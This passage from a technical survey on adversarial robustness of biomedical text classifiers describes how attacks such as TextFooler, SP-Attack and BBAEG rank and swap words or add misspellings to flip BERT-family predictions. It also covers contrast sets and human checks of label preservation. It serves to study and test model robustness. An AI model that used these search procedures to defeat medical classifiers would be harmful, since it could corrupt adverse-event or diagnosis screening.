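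When swapping whole words to test a film-review classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way.) They also ruled out swapping function words or replacing a word with another form of itself. With at most two swaps per review, they found 41 successful examples, or 2% of the correctly classified items. The constraints may not explain the whole gap between this 2% and the other classifier's 98%, since the two classifiers differ in design, but they would have found more examples with a looser rule for word swaps.

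Using gradients does not always make an attack much stronger. Moradi and Samwald ran the TextBugger attack on BioBERT with and without gradients. With word swaps, gradients lowered BioBERT's score by a further 0.8 to 4.3 points, depending on the task. With misspellings, they made no consistent difference.

### Searching with output scores: TextFooler

TextFooler needs only the classifier's probabilities. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it. Writing x∖w for the text without word w, the importance of w is

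$$I_w=\begin{cases}p_y(x)-p_y(x_{\setminus w}) & \text{if the label stays } y\\[4pt] \big[p_y(x)-p_y(x_{\setminus w})\big]+\big[p_b(x_{\setminus w})-p_b(x)\big] & \text{if the label becomes } b\end{cases}$$

The second line gives extra weight to words whose removal flips the label. TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" from the ranking and works down the list. For each word it takes these steps:

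1. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours from a table of word vectors, keeping only those above a similarity threshold. Jin and colleagues give the threshold as 0.7, though Morris and colleagues give 0.5 for the same attack.
2. It removes candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the text before the swap, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Candidates that lower the similarity too much drop out.
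4. It runs the classifier on what is left. If any candidates flip the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers p_y most and moves on to the next word.

The following example is invented, including all the scores. A classifier gives the sentence "Severe headache developed after the second dose" a probability of 0.90 for "adverse event" and 0.10 for "no adverse event". Deleting each word gives these results:

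| Deleted word | Probability of "adverse event" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| headache | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| developed | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| severe | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| dose | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| second | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Deleting "headache" flips the label, so its importance is (0.90 − 0.42) + (0.58 − 0.10) = 0.96, and TextFooler starts there. Suppose that three candidates survive the part-of-speech filter and that the sentence-similarity threshold is 0.88:

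| Replacement for "headache" | Sentence similarity | Probability of "adverse event" |
|---|---|---|
| migraine | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| cephalalgia | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| nuisance | 0.81 | rejected before the classifier runs |

Neither surviving candidate brings the probability below 0.50, so TextFooler keeps the one that lowers it most, "cephalalgia" (a technical word for headache), and moves on to "developed". Replacing "developed" with "arose" gives a similarity of 0.94 and a probability of 0.47, while "emerged" gives 0.91 and 0.44. Both flip the label, so TextFooler selects "arose", which has the higher similarity, and returns "Severe cephalalgia arose after the second dose". The search took 12 classifier runs: one for the original, seven for the deletions and four for the candidates.

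The ranking accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random but kept the rest of the procedure, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

The similarity check in step 3 covers only the swapped word and the seven words on either side, according to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022). In Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, the check compares each new version with the text as edited so far rather than with the original, so small shifts in meaning could add up without any single edit failing the check.

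### Attacks that change a single word

Many successful attacks need very little editing. Xu and colleagues found that 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on a BERT film-review classifier changed only one word. The share was 66% for CLARE, an attack that uses a masked language model to generate replacements. Often the same word worked in many sentences. For instance, inserting "online" into business stories repeatedly made a classifier label them as technology.

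Xu and colleagues therefore measured how many sentences each word can flip. Let D⁺ be the correctly classified sentences and V the vocabulary. A word's flip capability, κ(w), is the share of sentences in D⁺ whose label changes when w replaces some word in them, at whichever position works. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all sentence–word pairs for which no position works, which makes it one minus the average flip capability:

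$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

Computing this exactly for one BERT classifier took 197 GPU hours for news topics and 115 for film reviews. Robustness was 90.9% on news topics and 83.8% on film reviews. For the reviews, 95% of vocabulary words could each flip the predicted label of at least 12.4% of sentences, and the most powerful 0.1% could flip as many as 49.4%. These figures don't account for changes in meaning, so a flip counts against the classifier even when it is correct, as when "dreadful" replaces "wonderful".

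Their attack, SP-Attack, brings meaning back in. It takes the 50 words with the highest flip capability, tries them at every position, and collects up to 50 versions that change the label. It then picks the version with the highest score on

$$3\cos\big(H(x'),H(x)\big)-20\,\frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{\text{PPL}(x)}$$

where H is a sentence vector and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected BERT finds the wording. The weights strongly favour fluent text over faithful text. A 10% rise in perplexity costs 2 points, while a fall in similarity from 0.95 to 0.85 costs only 0.3. What mainly protects the meaning is the rule that a success counts only if the similarity exceeds 0.8.

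SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews. It requires gradients only to find the 50 words, so an insider could compute the list and give it to someone who can only submit text.

To check that two sentences mean the same, the paper uses the sentence vectors, BERT's perplexity and human raters. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an article from MIT, where much of the research took place, writes instead that a large language model interprets and compares the meanings. A language model could do this, but its judgments would also need checking against human ones, since it may overlook the same distinctions as the classifier.

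The paper's 49.4% is a share of sentences, not of all label flips, though Chandler also reports that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of them. On film reviews, the average flip capability is 16.2%, so if the top 0.1% of words each flip about half the sentences, they account for only about 0.3% of all flips. Each of these words is useful to an attacker because it works on many sentences, but removing them would leave nearly all flips in place.

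### Adapting the edits to medical text

General word vectors have poor coverage of drug and disease names. In TextFooler, Moradi and Samwald replaced the word vectors with ones trained on PubMed Central, a collection of full-text biomedical articles, and the sentence-similarity model with a version of BioBERT trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning.

Both changes improve coverage, but they may weaken the check that edits preserve meaning. TextFooler originally used vectors corrected by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Moradi and Samwald describe their PubMed Central vectors as GloVe, a method that learns from which words occur near each other, and mention no such correction, so opposites such as "increased" and "decreased" may have similar vectors. Using BioBERT to approve edits to text that BioBERT will classify is also somewhat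 circular, because the model may miss the same distinctions in both tasks.

A medical thesaurus is a more reliable source of synonyms than closeness between vectors. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, combines terms from many medical vocabularies and gives all the names for a concept the same identifier. A program can find a disease name in the text, look up its identifier and substitute another name that shares it. The main difficulty is identifying the right concept, especially for abbreviations with several meanings.

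Mondal (2021), in *BBAEG*, built an attack around this kind of lookup, with synonyms from MeSH, the library's subject headings, for diseases and from the DrugBank database for drugs. A program first marks the drug and disease names, including names of several words, and the attack ranks words by deletion as TextFooler does. It then tries its edits in a fixed order:

- It replaces a whole drug or disease name with a listed synonym. For other words, BERT suggests ten replacements, and the attack keeps those with the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.75.
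- If no synonym flips the label, it scrambles two characters or adds some at the start or end of the word.
- If that fails too, it writes numbers out in words, so that "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old".

Replacing whole names avoids some obvious errors. In a sentence about clozapine and pulmonary eosinophilia, BBAEG replaced the two terms with "clozapinum" and "Loeffler Syndrome". BAE, an attack that uses only BERT's suggestions, used "hydrochloride" and "pulmonary disease", which loses both the drug and the diagnosis. Thesaurus synonyms can still be inexact or outdated. Loeffler syndrome usually refers to one passing form of pulmonary eosinophilia, and BBAEG replaced "schizophrenia" with "dementia praecox", a term doctors abandoned long ago.

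Mondal ran the three attacks on classifiers that decide whether a sentence mentions an adverse drug event. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | After TextFooler | After BAE | After BBAEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85 | 59 | 60 | 54 |
| RoBERTa | 86 | 75 | 74 | 70 |
| BioBERT | 87 | 51 | 48 | 45 |
| SciBERT | 88 | 53 | 56 | 50 |
| ClinicalBERT | 81 | 54 | 58 | 50 |

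BBAEG lowered the accuracy of all five classifiers in the table by 3 to 5 points more than the better of its two rivals. It also beat both rivals against these models on a set of tweets, though TextFooler was more effective there against an older kind of network. The medical synonyms can't account for the whole advantage, because BBAEG could also misspell words and its rivals couldn't. In Mondal's breakdown by type of edit, rotating characters cut accuracy by about 38 points on average and synonyms by about 35.

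### Tests that need no search

A search produces examples tailored to the model it attacks. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to edit film reviews until BERT misclassified them, but two older networks still classified 84% and 85% of the edited reviews correctly. Comparing models on a fixed set of such examples would therefore put the targeted model at an unfair disadvantage. Tests written without consulting any classifier can compare models fairly, and people need to check the sentences only once.

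In CheckList, the set of behavioural tests from the first section, the tester picks an ability, such as recognising that a side effect has occurred, and writes templates like "The patient developed [symptom] after taking [drug]". Filling the slots from lists gives hundreds of sentences. An invariance test might change the patient's home town and check that the prediction stays the same. A directional test might add "and the rash was severe" and check that the probability of "adverse event" doesn't fall by more than a small tolerance. Neither test needs labelled data, since each compares two outputs, but the results depend on whether the tester's expectations are correct.

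Contrast sets use real test items in place of templates. Someone who knows the task makes small changes to an item by hand, usually so that the correct label changes, and assigns the new labels. For "Symptoms resolved after the drug was stopped", a partner might read "Symptoms began after the drug was stopped". The tester can then report consistency:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{sets in which the classifier labels every item correctly}}{\text{all sets}}$$

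Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 original items right, and 70 of their 100 altered partners. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both items right, is between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the errors fall in the same pairs. A classifier that gives every sentence the same label has zero consistency on sets whose labels differ. Contrast sets take expert time, so they tend to be small, and the results depend on which changes the experts thought of.

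Controlled entity substitution changes one name and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. To test whether a classifier relies on particular drugs, a tester can put 50 drug names in turn into "The patient developed a rash after taking [drug]" and count how many get a label other than "adverse event". The names need to be similar in length and rarity, because a long, unfamiliar name also splits into more subword tokens. Swapping the drug doesn't change the correct label if the task is to detect whether an adverse event occurred, but it may change it if the task is to judge whether the treatment was appropriate.

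Testing with edits drawn up in advance can make a classifier look much more robust than searching for damaging edits does. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), a search found word substitutions that fooled a BERT classifier on 89.9% of film reviews. Yet for about 91% of the reviews, the label stayed the same under more than 90% of random substitutions. A list prepared in advance will therefore mostly miss the damaging edits.

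### Whether the edits keep the correct label

An attack's success rate measures oversensitivity only if the original labels are still correct for the edited texts. Few of the candidate replacement words are true synonyms, which gives reason for doubt. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had changed in news stories and examined the 30 nearest candidates for each in the counter-fitted vectors. According to the dictionary database WordNet, an average of only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the relevant sense, and another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense. When BERT generated the candidates by filling in a blank, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36.

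Candidates drawn directly from WordNet can still be wrong, because words have several senses. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee classified 26,600 word swaps made by an attack that uses WordNet and found that 75% relied on the wrong sense. This figure probably overstates how many swaps were bad, since a program guessed the intended senses and WordNet draws very fine distinctions between senses. A word can also be an acceptable replacement without appearing on WordNet's list.

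Human readers can judge more directly whether an attack sentence keeps its original label, but studies disagree. The table shows the percentage of attack sentences from film or service reviews that people judged to have kept their label.

| Attack | Jin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 92 | 69 | 86 |
| CLARE | – | 83 | 55 |
| SP-Attack | – | 93 | – |

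The last column comes from the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). Its 378 participants labelled over 3,000 texts, some original and some generated by nine attacks, without seeing each text's counterpart. They gave the expected label to 71.9% of the attack texts and 88.8% of the originals.

The figure for the originals matters, because people also mislabel sentences that nobody has edited. Let a be their accuracy on originals and h the share of attack texts to which they give the original label. If a share v of attack texts truly keeps its label, and people are equally reliable on both kinds of text, then with two possible labels

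$$h=va+(1-v)(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{h+a-1}{2a-1}$$

This gives about 78% for the nine attacks together, 96% for TextFooler, and 57% for both CLARE and BAE. These estimates are rough because people are probably less reliable at judging clumsily edited text. Still, they suggest that most of TextFooler's edits to reviews leave the sentiment intact, while CLARE and BAE often change it.

The label is harder to preserve in other tasks. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy on TextFooler's examples fell to 71.5% when the task was to judge whether two questions were duplicates, partly because of substitutions like "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". Jin and colleagues themselves found lower agreement on whether one sentence follows from another (85%) than on film reviews. Changing "kid" to "girl" doesn't affect the tone of a review, but "a girl is running"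 no longer follows from a sentence about a kid.

Attacks succeed much less often when they have to preserve meaning as well as the label. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and the average was 3.28, close to "not sure". They then raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, the levels at which people tended to agree that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Most of the fall came from the word-similarity rule, since removing it alone raised the success rate on film reviews to 52.9%.

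Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people individual word substitutions in context and asked whether each preserved the meaning of the fragment. Of TextFooler's substitutions, 24% got an average rating of at least "somewhat agree". If substitutions are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are acceptable is 6% (0.24²) for an attack with two and 1.4% for an attack with three. Averaging over the number of words that attacks change, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

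Some of the classifier's apparent errors in that 96% are still real errors. In one film review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances". A strict reader might object to the substitution, but the review is still negative. The stricter thresholds also reject many substitutions that people consider acceptable, as Hauser and colleagues point out, so 10.6% probably underestimates how often a valid attack exists.

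Published success rates should therefore be reduced by an amount that depends on the standard for a valid edit. TextFooler's success rate of about 87% against BERT on film reviews falls to 83% with the corrected estimate from Dyrmishi and colleagues, or to 60% if 69% of successful edits are valid, as Xu and colleagues estimated. These reduced rates are lower bounds on what a search could achieve, because TextFooler stops at its first success and might have found a valid edit if it had continued. People might not write much better attacks than programs do. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that attack sentences written by people under similar constraints were about as natural and grammatical as those from programs.

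Checking changes to medical text also requires medical knowledge. In one of Moradi and Samwald's examples, the first sentence reports changes on a heart tracing and a scan, and the second, which is supposed to follow from it, mentions "acute STEMI" (a type of heart attack). When their attack replaced "acute STEMI" with "severe STEMI", BioBERT's answer changed from "follows" to "neutral". Moradi and Samwald count this as an error in the performance drops they report, and a layperson might well agree, but a clinician could defend the new answer because the findings don't establish that the heart attack is severe.

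Mondal had two biomedical experts label 100 sentences from each attack on BERT. On the adverse-event sentences, the experts gave the expected label to 78% of TextFooler's sentences, 84% of BAE's and 90% of BBAEG's. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its share lowers TextFooler's rate from 31% to 24% and BBAEG's from 36% to 33%, which widens BBAEG's lead from about 6 points to 9. This adjustment is approximate because it counts any mistakes the experts made as faults in the edits.

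## Misspellings and subword vocabularies

A misspelling seldom changes the correct label, so it is a cleaner test of oversensitivity than a synonym. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) showed ten people with medical training 30 clinical texts with random typos or small changes such as a different verb tense. By majority vote, 87% of the texts were understandable and had kept their meaning, 3% had changed meaning, and the rest were ties. A BERT-style model is at a disadvantage compared with these readers because it receives subword tokens instead of letters, and one wrong letter can change every token in a word.

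### How a typo changes the tokens

BERT's tokenizer splits each word into tokens from left to right. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on to the end.

Suppose an invented general vocabulary contains "war" as a word beginning and "far", "in", "rin", "a" and "f" as continuations. An invented specialised vocabulary has the same entries plus the whole word "warfarin", a drug that prevents blood clots. Swapping two letters in the drug's name gives these results:

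| | General vocabulary | Specialised vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| "warfarin" | war-far-in | warfarin |
| "warafrin" | war-a-f-rin | war-a-f-rin |
| Original tokens that remain | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Extra tokens | 1 | 3 |

With the specialised vocabulary, the typo replaces one vector, which pretraining shaped on every sentence about warfarin, with four that have no particular link to the drug. With the general vocabulary, the first vector stays the same, and the model already had to build the drug's meaning from pieces. The typo also shifts every later word by three positions under the specialised vocabulary, compared with one under the general vocabulary.

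Real vocabularies differ in the same way. In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) built a vocabulary from clinical notes and biomedical abstracts. It keeps "paracetamol" whole, while BERT's vocabulary splits it into para-ce-tam-ol. In a medical sample of a million tokens, about 13% of word occurrences were whole in the medical vocabulary but split in BERT's. A typo in one of those words causes a larger jump with the medical vocabulary than with BERT's.

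The text used to build a vocabulary also affects which typos it contains. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vocabulary built from web pages is more likely to have "teh" as a single token than one built from carefully edited text. Journal abstracts are edited, so a vocabulary built from them probably has few single tokens for typos.

A larger increase in token count does not necessarily cause more wrong labels, because the surrounding words may still determine the answer. In TokSuite, a controlled test on general text, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers, then gave them 40 easy questions with and without changes such as typos and scanning errors. In English, these changes reduced accuracy by 10% to 19% of its original value, depending on the tokenizer. Neither vocabulary size nor the share of words that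 a tokenizer splits explained the differences in robustness. A model that reads single bytes, and so has no long tokens for a typo to break up, had a 14% reduction, compared with an average of 15%. These models complete text and have no medical pretraining, but the results give reason to doubt that vocabulary alone determines how much a typo reduces accuracy.

Individual cases from medical records differ in whether subword splitting appears to cause errors. Bio-ClinicalBERT splits "flualprazolam", a sedative, into five pieces, yet *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* describes a death record in which the name was misspelt and the model still detected a drug of this class. The model assigned a probability of 0.58, and the human labeller had missed the drug. *Ontology-Based Medication Named Entity Recognition Using Pretrained Transformer Models* reports an error that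 involved no misspelling. Two clinical models labelled "100u/10ml" as a number when the expected label was a unit of measure, apparently because the tokenizer's split begins with "100". The paper adds that the two labels partly reflect a disagreement about how to treat compound terms.

### Misspellings found by search

Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned four specialist models on five tasks. The models were BioBERT, SciBERT, Bio-ClinicalBERT and BioMed-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with further pretraining on 2.7 million biomedical papers. They generated misspellings with HotFlip, TextBugger with and without gradients, and DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug ranks words by their effect on the model's output, then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts characters in the highest-ranked words. The table shows results averaged over the four models. Scores are F1 or accuracy, except for sentence similarity, where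 they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Unedited score | Drop from character edits | Drop from word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of sentences in abstracts (PubMed-RCT) | 92.0 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| Disease–treatment relations (BioText) | 90.8 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Answers to research questions (PubMed-QA) | 82.5 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Similarity of clinical sentences (MedSTS) | 87.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
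| Inference between clinical sentences (MedNLI) | 86.2 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Average | 87.8 | 21.0 | 18.9 |

PubMed-RCT had the largest drops. Under HotFlip's character edits, Bio-ClinicalBERT fell from 91.6 to 64.1. This is partly because scores on this task started higher, but the average drop from character edits was also the largest as a share of the starting score, at 27% compared with 22% to 24% elsewhere. Moradi and Samwald suggest that simpler tasks are easier to attack. Another possible explanation is that a sentence's role often depends on one or two stock words, such as "aimed" or "randomized", which the attack's search will find.

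They attribute the greater harm from misspellings to word pieces that rarely appeared in the training data. This fits the warfarin example, but they did not measure how rare the pieces were. A two-point gap could also arise because only replacement words have to resemble the original in meaning or part of speech.

All four models lost a similar number of points to character edits, from 20.5 for Bio-ClinicalBERT to 21.6 for BioMed-RoBERTa. SciBERT, which has its own scientific vocabulary, lost 21.0, almost the same as BioBERT, which uses BERT's vocabulary.

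The study included no general model, so it can't show whether domain pretraining made the problem better or worse. General models have it too. *CharBERT* (2020) reports that BERT's performance fell by more than 30% on test sets with random typos in words of four or more letters. The tasks and the amount of noise differ too much to compare that figure with the 21 points.

The 21 points also depend on how long the attacks searched, since each additional misspelling is another chance to flip the label. Moradi and Samwald give no limit on edits or queries, so their figures are results for particular settings, not upper limits on the damage. TextFooler, which reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5% in tests by Jin and colleagues, left BioBERT with a score of 70.6 on PubMed-RCT. Differences in the text may explain some of that gap, but the settings probably matter too.

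Random typos lower accuracy less than typos chosen by search, but still substantially. Moradi and colleagues tested Bio-ClinicalBERT, which they call ClinicalBERT, on the same inference task without any search. Its accuracy, 82.4% on unedited text, fell by 6.3 points with at most one character edit per item and by 12.2 points with at most four. In one pair of sentences, the misspellings "symtpoms" and "seveer" changed the answer from "contradiction" to "neutral". The four misspelling attacks with search lowered the score of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned separately, by an average of 17.0 points.

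Misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common errors lowered performance by 8.4 points, while random deletions, insertions, repetitions, replacements and swaps each lowered it by between 5.3 and 6.2. Tests that use only random errors may therefore understate the effect of common misspellings.

### Typos and synonyms in chemical and disease names

Scores can fall much further, even without a search, if the typos are in the words that matter. In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) altered medical terms in articles used to test models on marking chemical or disease names, a task that requires labeling each word instead of the whole text. They compared a BERT model further pretrained on PubMed abstracts with one further pretrained on both the abstracts and the MIMIC-III hospital notes.

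A program picked out the medical terms and misspelled each word in them. In one test it swapped two neighbouring letters, which turned "heart valve prosthesis" into "herat vavle protshesis" and "warfarin" into "warafrin". In another it replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. In a third test, the program replaced chemical and disease names with the most similar or related term in UMLS, the medical thesaurus. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

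| Names to mark | Pretraining text | Unedited | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | PubMed | 0.901 | 0.583 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
| Chemicals | PubMed and notes | 0.894 | 0.728 | 0.578 | 0.741 |
| Diseases | PubMed | 0.838 | 0.441 | 0.368 | 0.362 |
| Diseases | PubMed and notes | 0.828 | 0.467 | 0.360 | 0.345 |

Keyboard typos cut the PubMed model's recall on disease names from 84% to 28% and its precision from 83% to 54%. F1 fell more for diseases than for chemicals, which Araujo and colleagues attribute to the dataset having more marked diseases (5,818) than chemicals (4,409). But F1 is calculated from proportions, so a larger number of names would not by itself lower it. A likelier reason is that many disease names have several words, each with its own typo, and the model has to get the whole name right.

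The drop to 0.362 with synonyms is harder to interpret, because related terms don't always mean the same thing. In the published example, "warfarin" became "potassium warfarin", which also changes where the name begins. Some apparent errors may therefore be faults in the test.

Adding hospital notes to pretraining appears to help against swapped letters and hurt against keyboard typos. The effect is large for chemicals and small for diseases, and it has no obvious cause. For chemicals, it may come from an error in the published table. Araujo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on edited examples, and training on an edit raised the score for that edit in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the model with hospital notes, whose score on swapped letters in chemical names fell from 0.728 to 0.638. If the table switched that model's scores for swaps and keyboard typos before this training,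 the correct starting score would be 0.578 and the 12th case would also be a rise. The hospital notes would then have made almost no difference for chemicals.

A smaller test on the similarity of biomedical sentences doesn't show the same pattern. Typos lowered the PubMed model's correlation with human ratings from 0.829 to about 0.76. For the model with hospital notes, the correlation fell from 0.832 to 0.656 with keyboard typos and 0.622 with swaps, so the notes made the drop larger for both kinds of typo. Synonyms slightly raised both models' correlations. Araujo and colleagues had edited only one sentence in each pair, and they suspect that the synonym was sometimes closer to the other sentence's wording.

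### Building word vectors from characters

One response to the problem is to drop the subword vocabulary. CharacterBERT keeps BERT's layers but calculates the starting vector of each word from its spelling:

1. It turns the word into a sequence of up to 50 characters and looks up a vector of 16 numbers for each.
2. It slides filters along the sequence. Each filter covers a window of one to seven characters and gives a high value where the characters match the pattern it has learned.
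3. It keeps only the highest value from each filter, which yields 2,048 numbers for the word.
4. Two further small layers combine these numbers, and a final step reduces them to a vector of 768, the same length as BERT's.

For a filter j that covers k characters, with weights w_j and a constant b_j, the second and third steps amount to

$$h_j=\max_t\big(w_j\cdot[c_t,\,c_{t+1},\dots,c_{t+k-1}]+b_j\big)$$

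where c_t is the vector of the character at position t. A typo affects only the windows that include it. "Warfarin" contains six different pairs of neighbouring letters, and "warafrin" still has four of them: "wa", "ar", "ri" and "in". Filters that respond to those pairs can give the same value as before. The protection is only partial, because half of the 2,048 numbers come from windows of seven characters, and a window that wide covers most of an eight-letter word.

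El Boukkouri and colleagues trained a medical CharacterBERT and a medical BERT under the same conditions, first on general text and then on hospital notes and biomedical abstracts. They fine-tuned both on MedNLI and added a typo to each test word with a fixed probability. On clean text, CharacterBERT led by less than one point. With typos in 40% of the words, it led by about five. When the training data also contained typos, both models handled typos better, and CharacterBERT still led.

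Far fewer than 40% of the words in most records contain typos, so the benefit should be smaller in practice. The medical BERT also used a general vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show how CharacterBERT compares with a model whose vocabulary keeps drug names whole. CharacterBERT took 55 hours to pretrain, while BERT took 26.5. It was also 19% slower to fine-tune on average, but slightly faster to run once trained.

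An older character-based design gives similar results. Moradi and colleagues also tested ClinicalELMo, a clinical version of ELMo, the model from which CharacterBERT takes its character filters. With up to four typos per item, ClinicalELMo lost 9.7 points of accuracy on MedNLI, while Bio-ClinicalBERT lost 12.2. ClinicalELMo was still slightly less accurate after the typos (68.8% against 70.2%) because it had started nearly four points behind.

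In some tasks, the label depends on the spelling itself. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, fine-tuned the same two medical models to decide whether a drug name is spelt correctly. On computer-generated typos, BERT scored an F1 of 0.859 and CharacterBERT 0.833. CharacterBERT's robustness may explain its lower score, since a vector that hardly changes after a typo carries less evidence of the typo. On unfamiliar names from real nursing-home records, however, CharacterBERT scored 0.696 and BERT 0.669.

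Both models did much worse on the real names, but stranger misspellings were not the main reason. The records contained errors such as "simethacone" for simethicone and "Zorfan" for Zofran, and Lu and colleagues found that their typo generator could have produced most of them. Of the 100 names from the wider set of records that every method in the study got wrong, 99 were spelt correctly, and most of those were brand names.

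### Errors in real typing, scanning and dictation

Measurements on real records from 2025 and 2026 show much smaller effects than the attacks. Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, studied progress notes from 26 Australian aged-care homes. About 7.5% of the tokens contained an error, such as "tioleted" for "toileted" or a missing space. They had a language model correct the notes, then trained classifiers on both versions to predict depression and falls. Correction changed the area under the ROC curve by only 0.002 to 0.004. For falls, this area is the chance that a classifier ranks a random resident who fell above one who didn't. When they separately added errors to cleaner hospital notes, performance fell noticeably once errors reached 10% of tokens.

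Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, studied errors in text extracted from PDF files. They used a fine-tuned BioBERT to classify 103 abstracts by topic, before and after a program repaired the text. The repair made no clear difference to F1. They conclude that BioBERT is fairly robust to mild noise, but 103 abstracts are too few to rule out a modest effect.

| Source of errors | Text | Model | Effect |
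|---|---|---|---|
| Search for misspellings (Moradi and Samwald) | Pairs of clinical sentences | Bio-ClinicalBERT | 17.0-point drop in accuracy |
| Up to four random typos (Moradi and colleagues) | Pairs of clinical sentences | Bio-ClinicalBERT | 12.2-point drop in accuracy |
| Up to one random typo (Moradi and colleagues) | Pairs of clinical sentences | Bio-ClinicalBERT | 6.3-point drop in accuracy |
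| Staff typing, 7.5% of tokens (Sarwar and colleagues) | Long care records | Simple classifiers, some using averaged ClinicalBERT vectors | Area under the curve changed by 0.002 to 0.004 |
| PDF extraction (Hassan and colleagues) | 103 abstracts | BioBERT | No clear difference in F1 |

The measures differ, so only the broad contrast is meaningful, and the use of real errors is not the only reason for it. A pair of clinical sentences may mention a symptom once, while a care record can mention it dozens of times with the correct spelling. Sarwar and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a record, which dilutes any single typo, and trained their classifiers on text with the same errors as the test text. Their correction removed only 54% of the errors in a sample that they checked by hand. The study therefore does not show that a classifier fine-tuned on clean sentences would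 cope equally well with a short, hurried note.

Scanning errors can also turn one valid code into another, which produces no unusual word pieces. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* describes cancer reports in which the scanning software read "MA" as "M1", the code for a cancer that has spread to distant organs. The language model then copied the wrong code. This was one of four cases in which a scanning error led to a wrong result.

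Dictation software makes this kind of error often, because it outputs real words even when it gets a word wrong. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, cites errors in about 7.4% of words, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. The most clinically important errors involve drug names, measurements and negation. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* tested eight systems on 100 recordings of surgical case reports. Between 30% and 68% of each system's transcripts contained at least one clinically significant error.

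These studies measured transcripts and did not test classifiers, so their results cannot be compared with the 17-point drop. Better handling of spelling would not help much with such transcription errors. In an example from *Beyond WER* (2026), a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the transcript omits "don't". Every remaining word is correctly spelt, and a classifier that reads the transcript accurately will record a rash that the patient denied having.

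## Synonyms, drug names and paraphrases

Two words can mean the same thing and still give a classifier very different input. "Tylenol" and "acetaminophen" name the same painkiller, but their spellings have little in common, and pretraining gives them similar vectors only to the extent that they appear in similar contexts. Their contexts differ because patients often use the brand name, while exam questions mostly use the generic one.

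Whether a synonym changes the predicted label depends on the margin. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 for one sentence and 0.55 for another. The log ratio of the two labels' probabilities is 2.2 for the first sentence and 0.2 for the second. If a synonym lowers both log ratios by 0.5, the first sentence keeps its label, with a probability of 0.85, but the second sentence's label flips because the probability of the correct label falls to 0.43.

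*Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) found that synonym edits cut the scores of BERT-based models by an average of 30.8% of their original values. However, automatic synonym edits can change which label is correct.

### Brand and generic drug names

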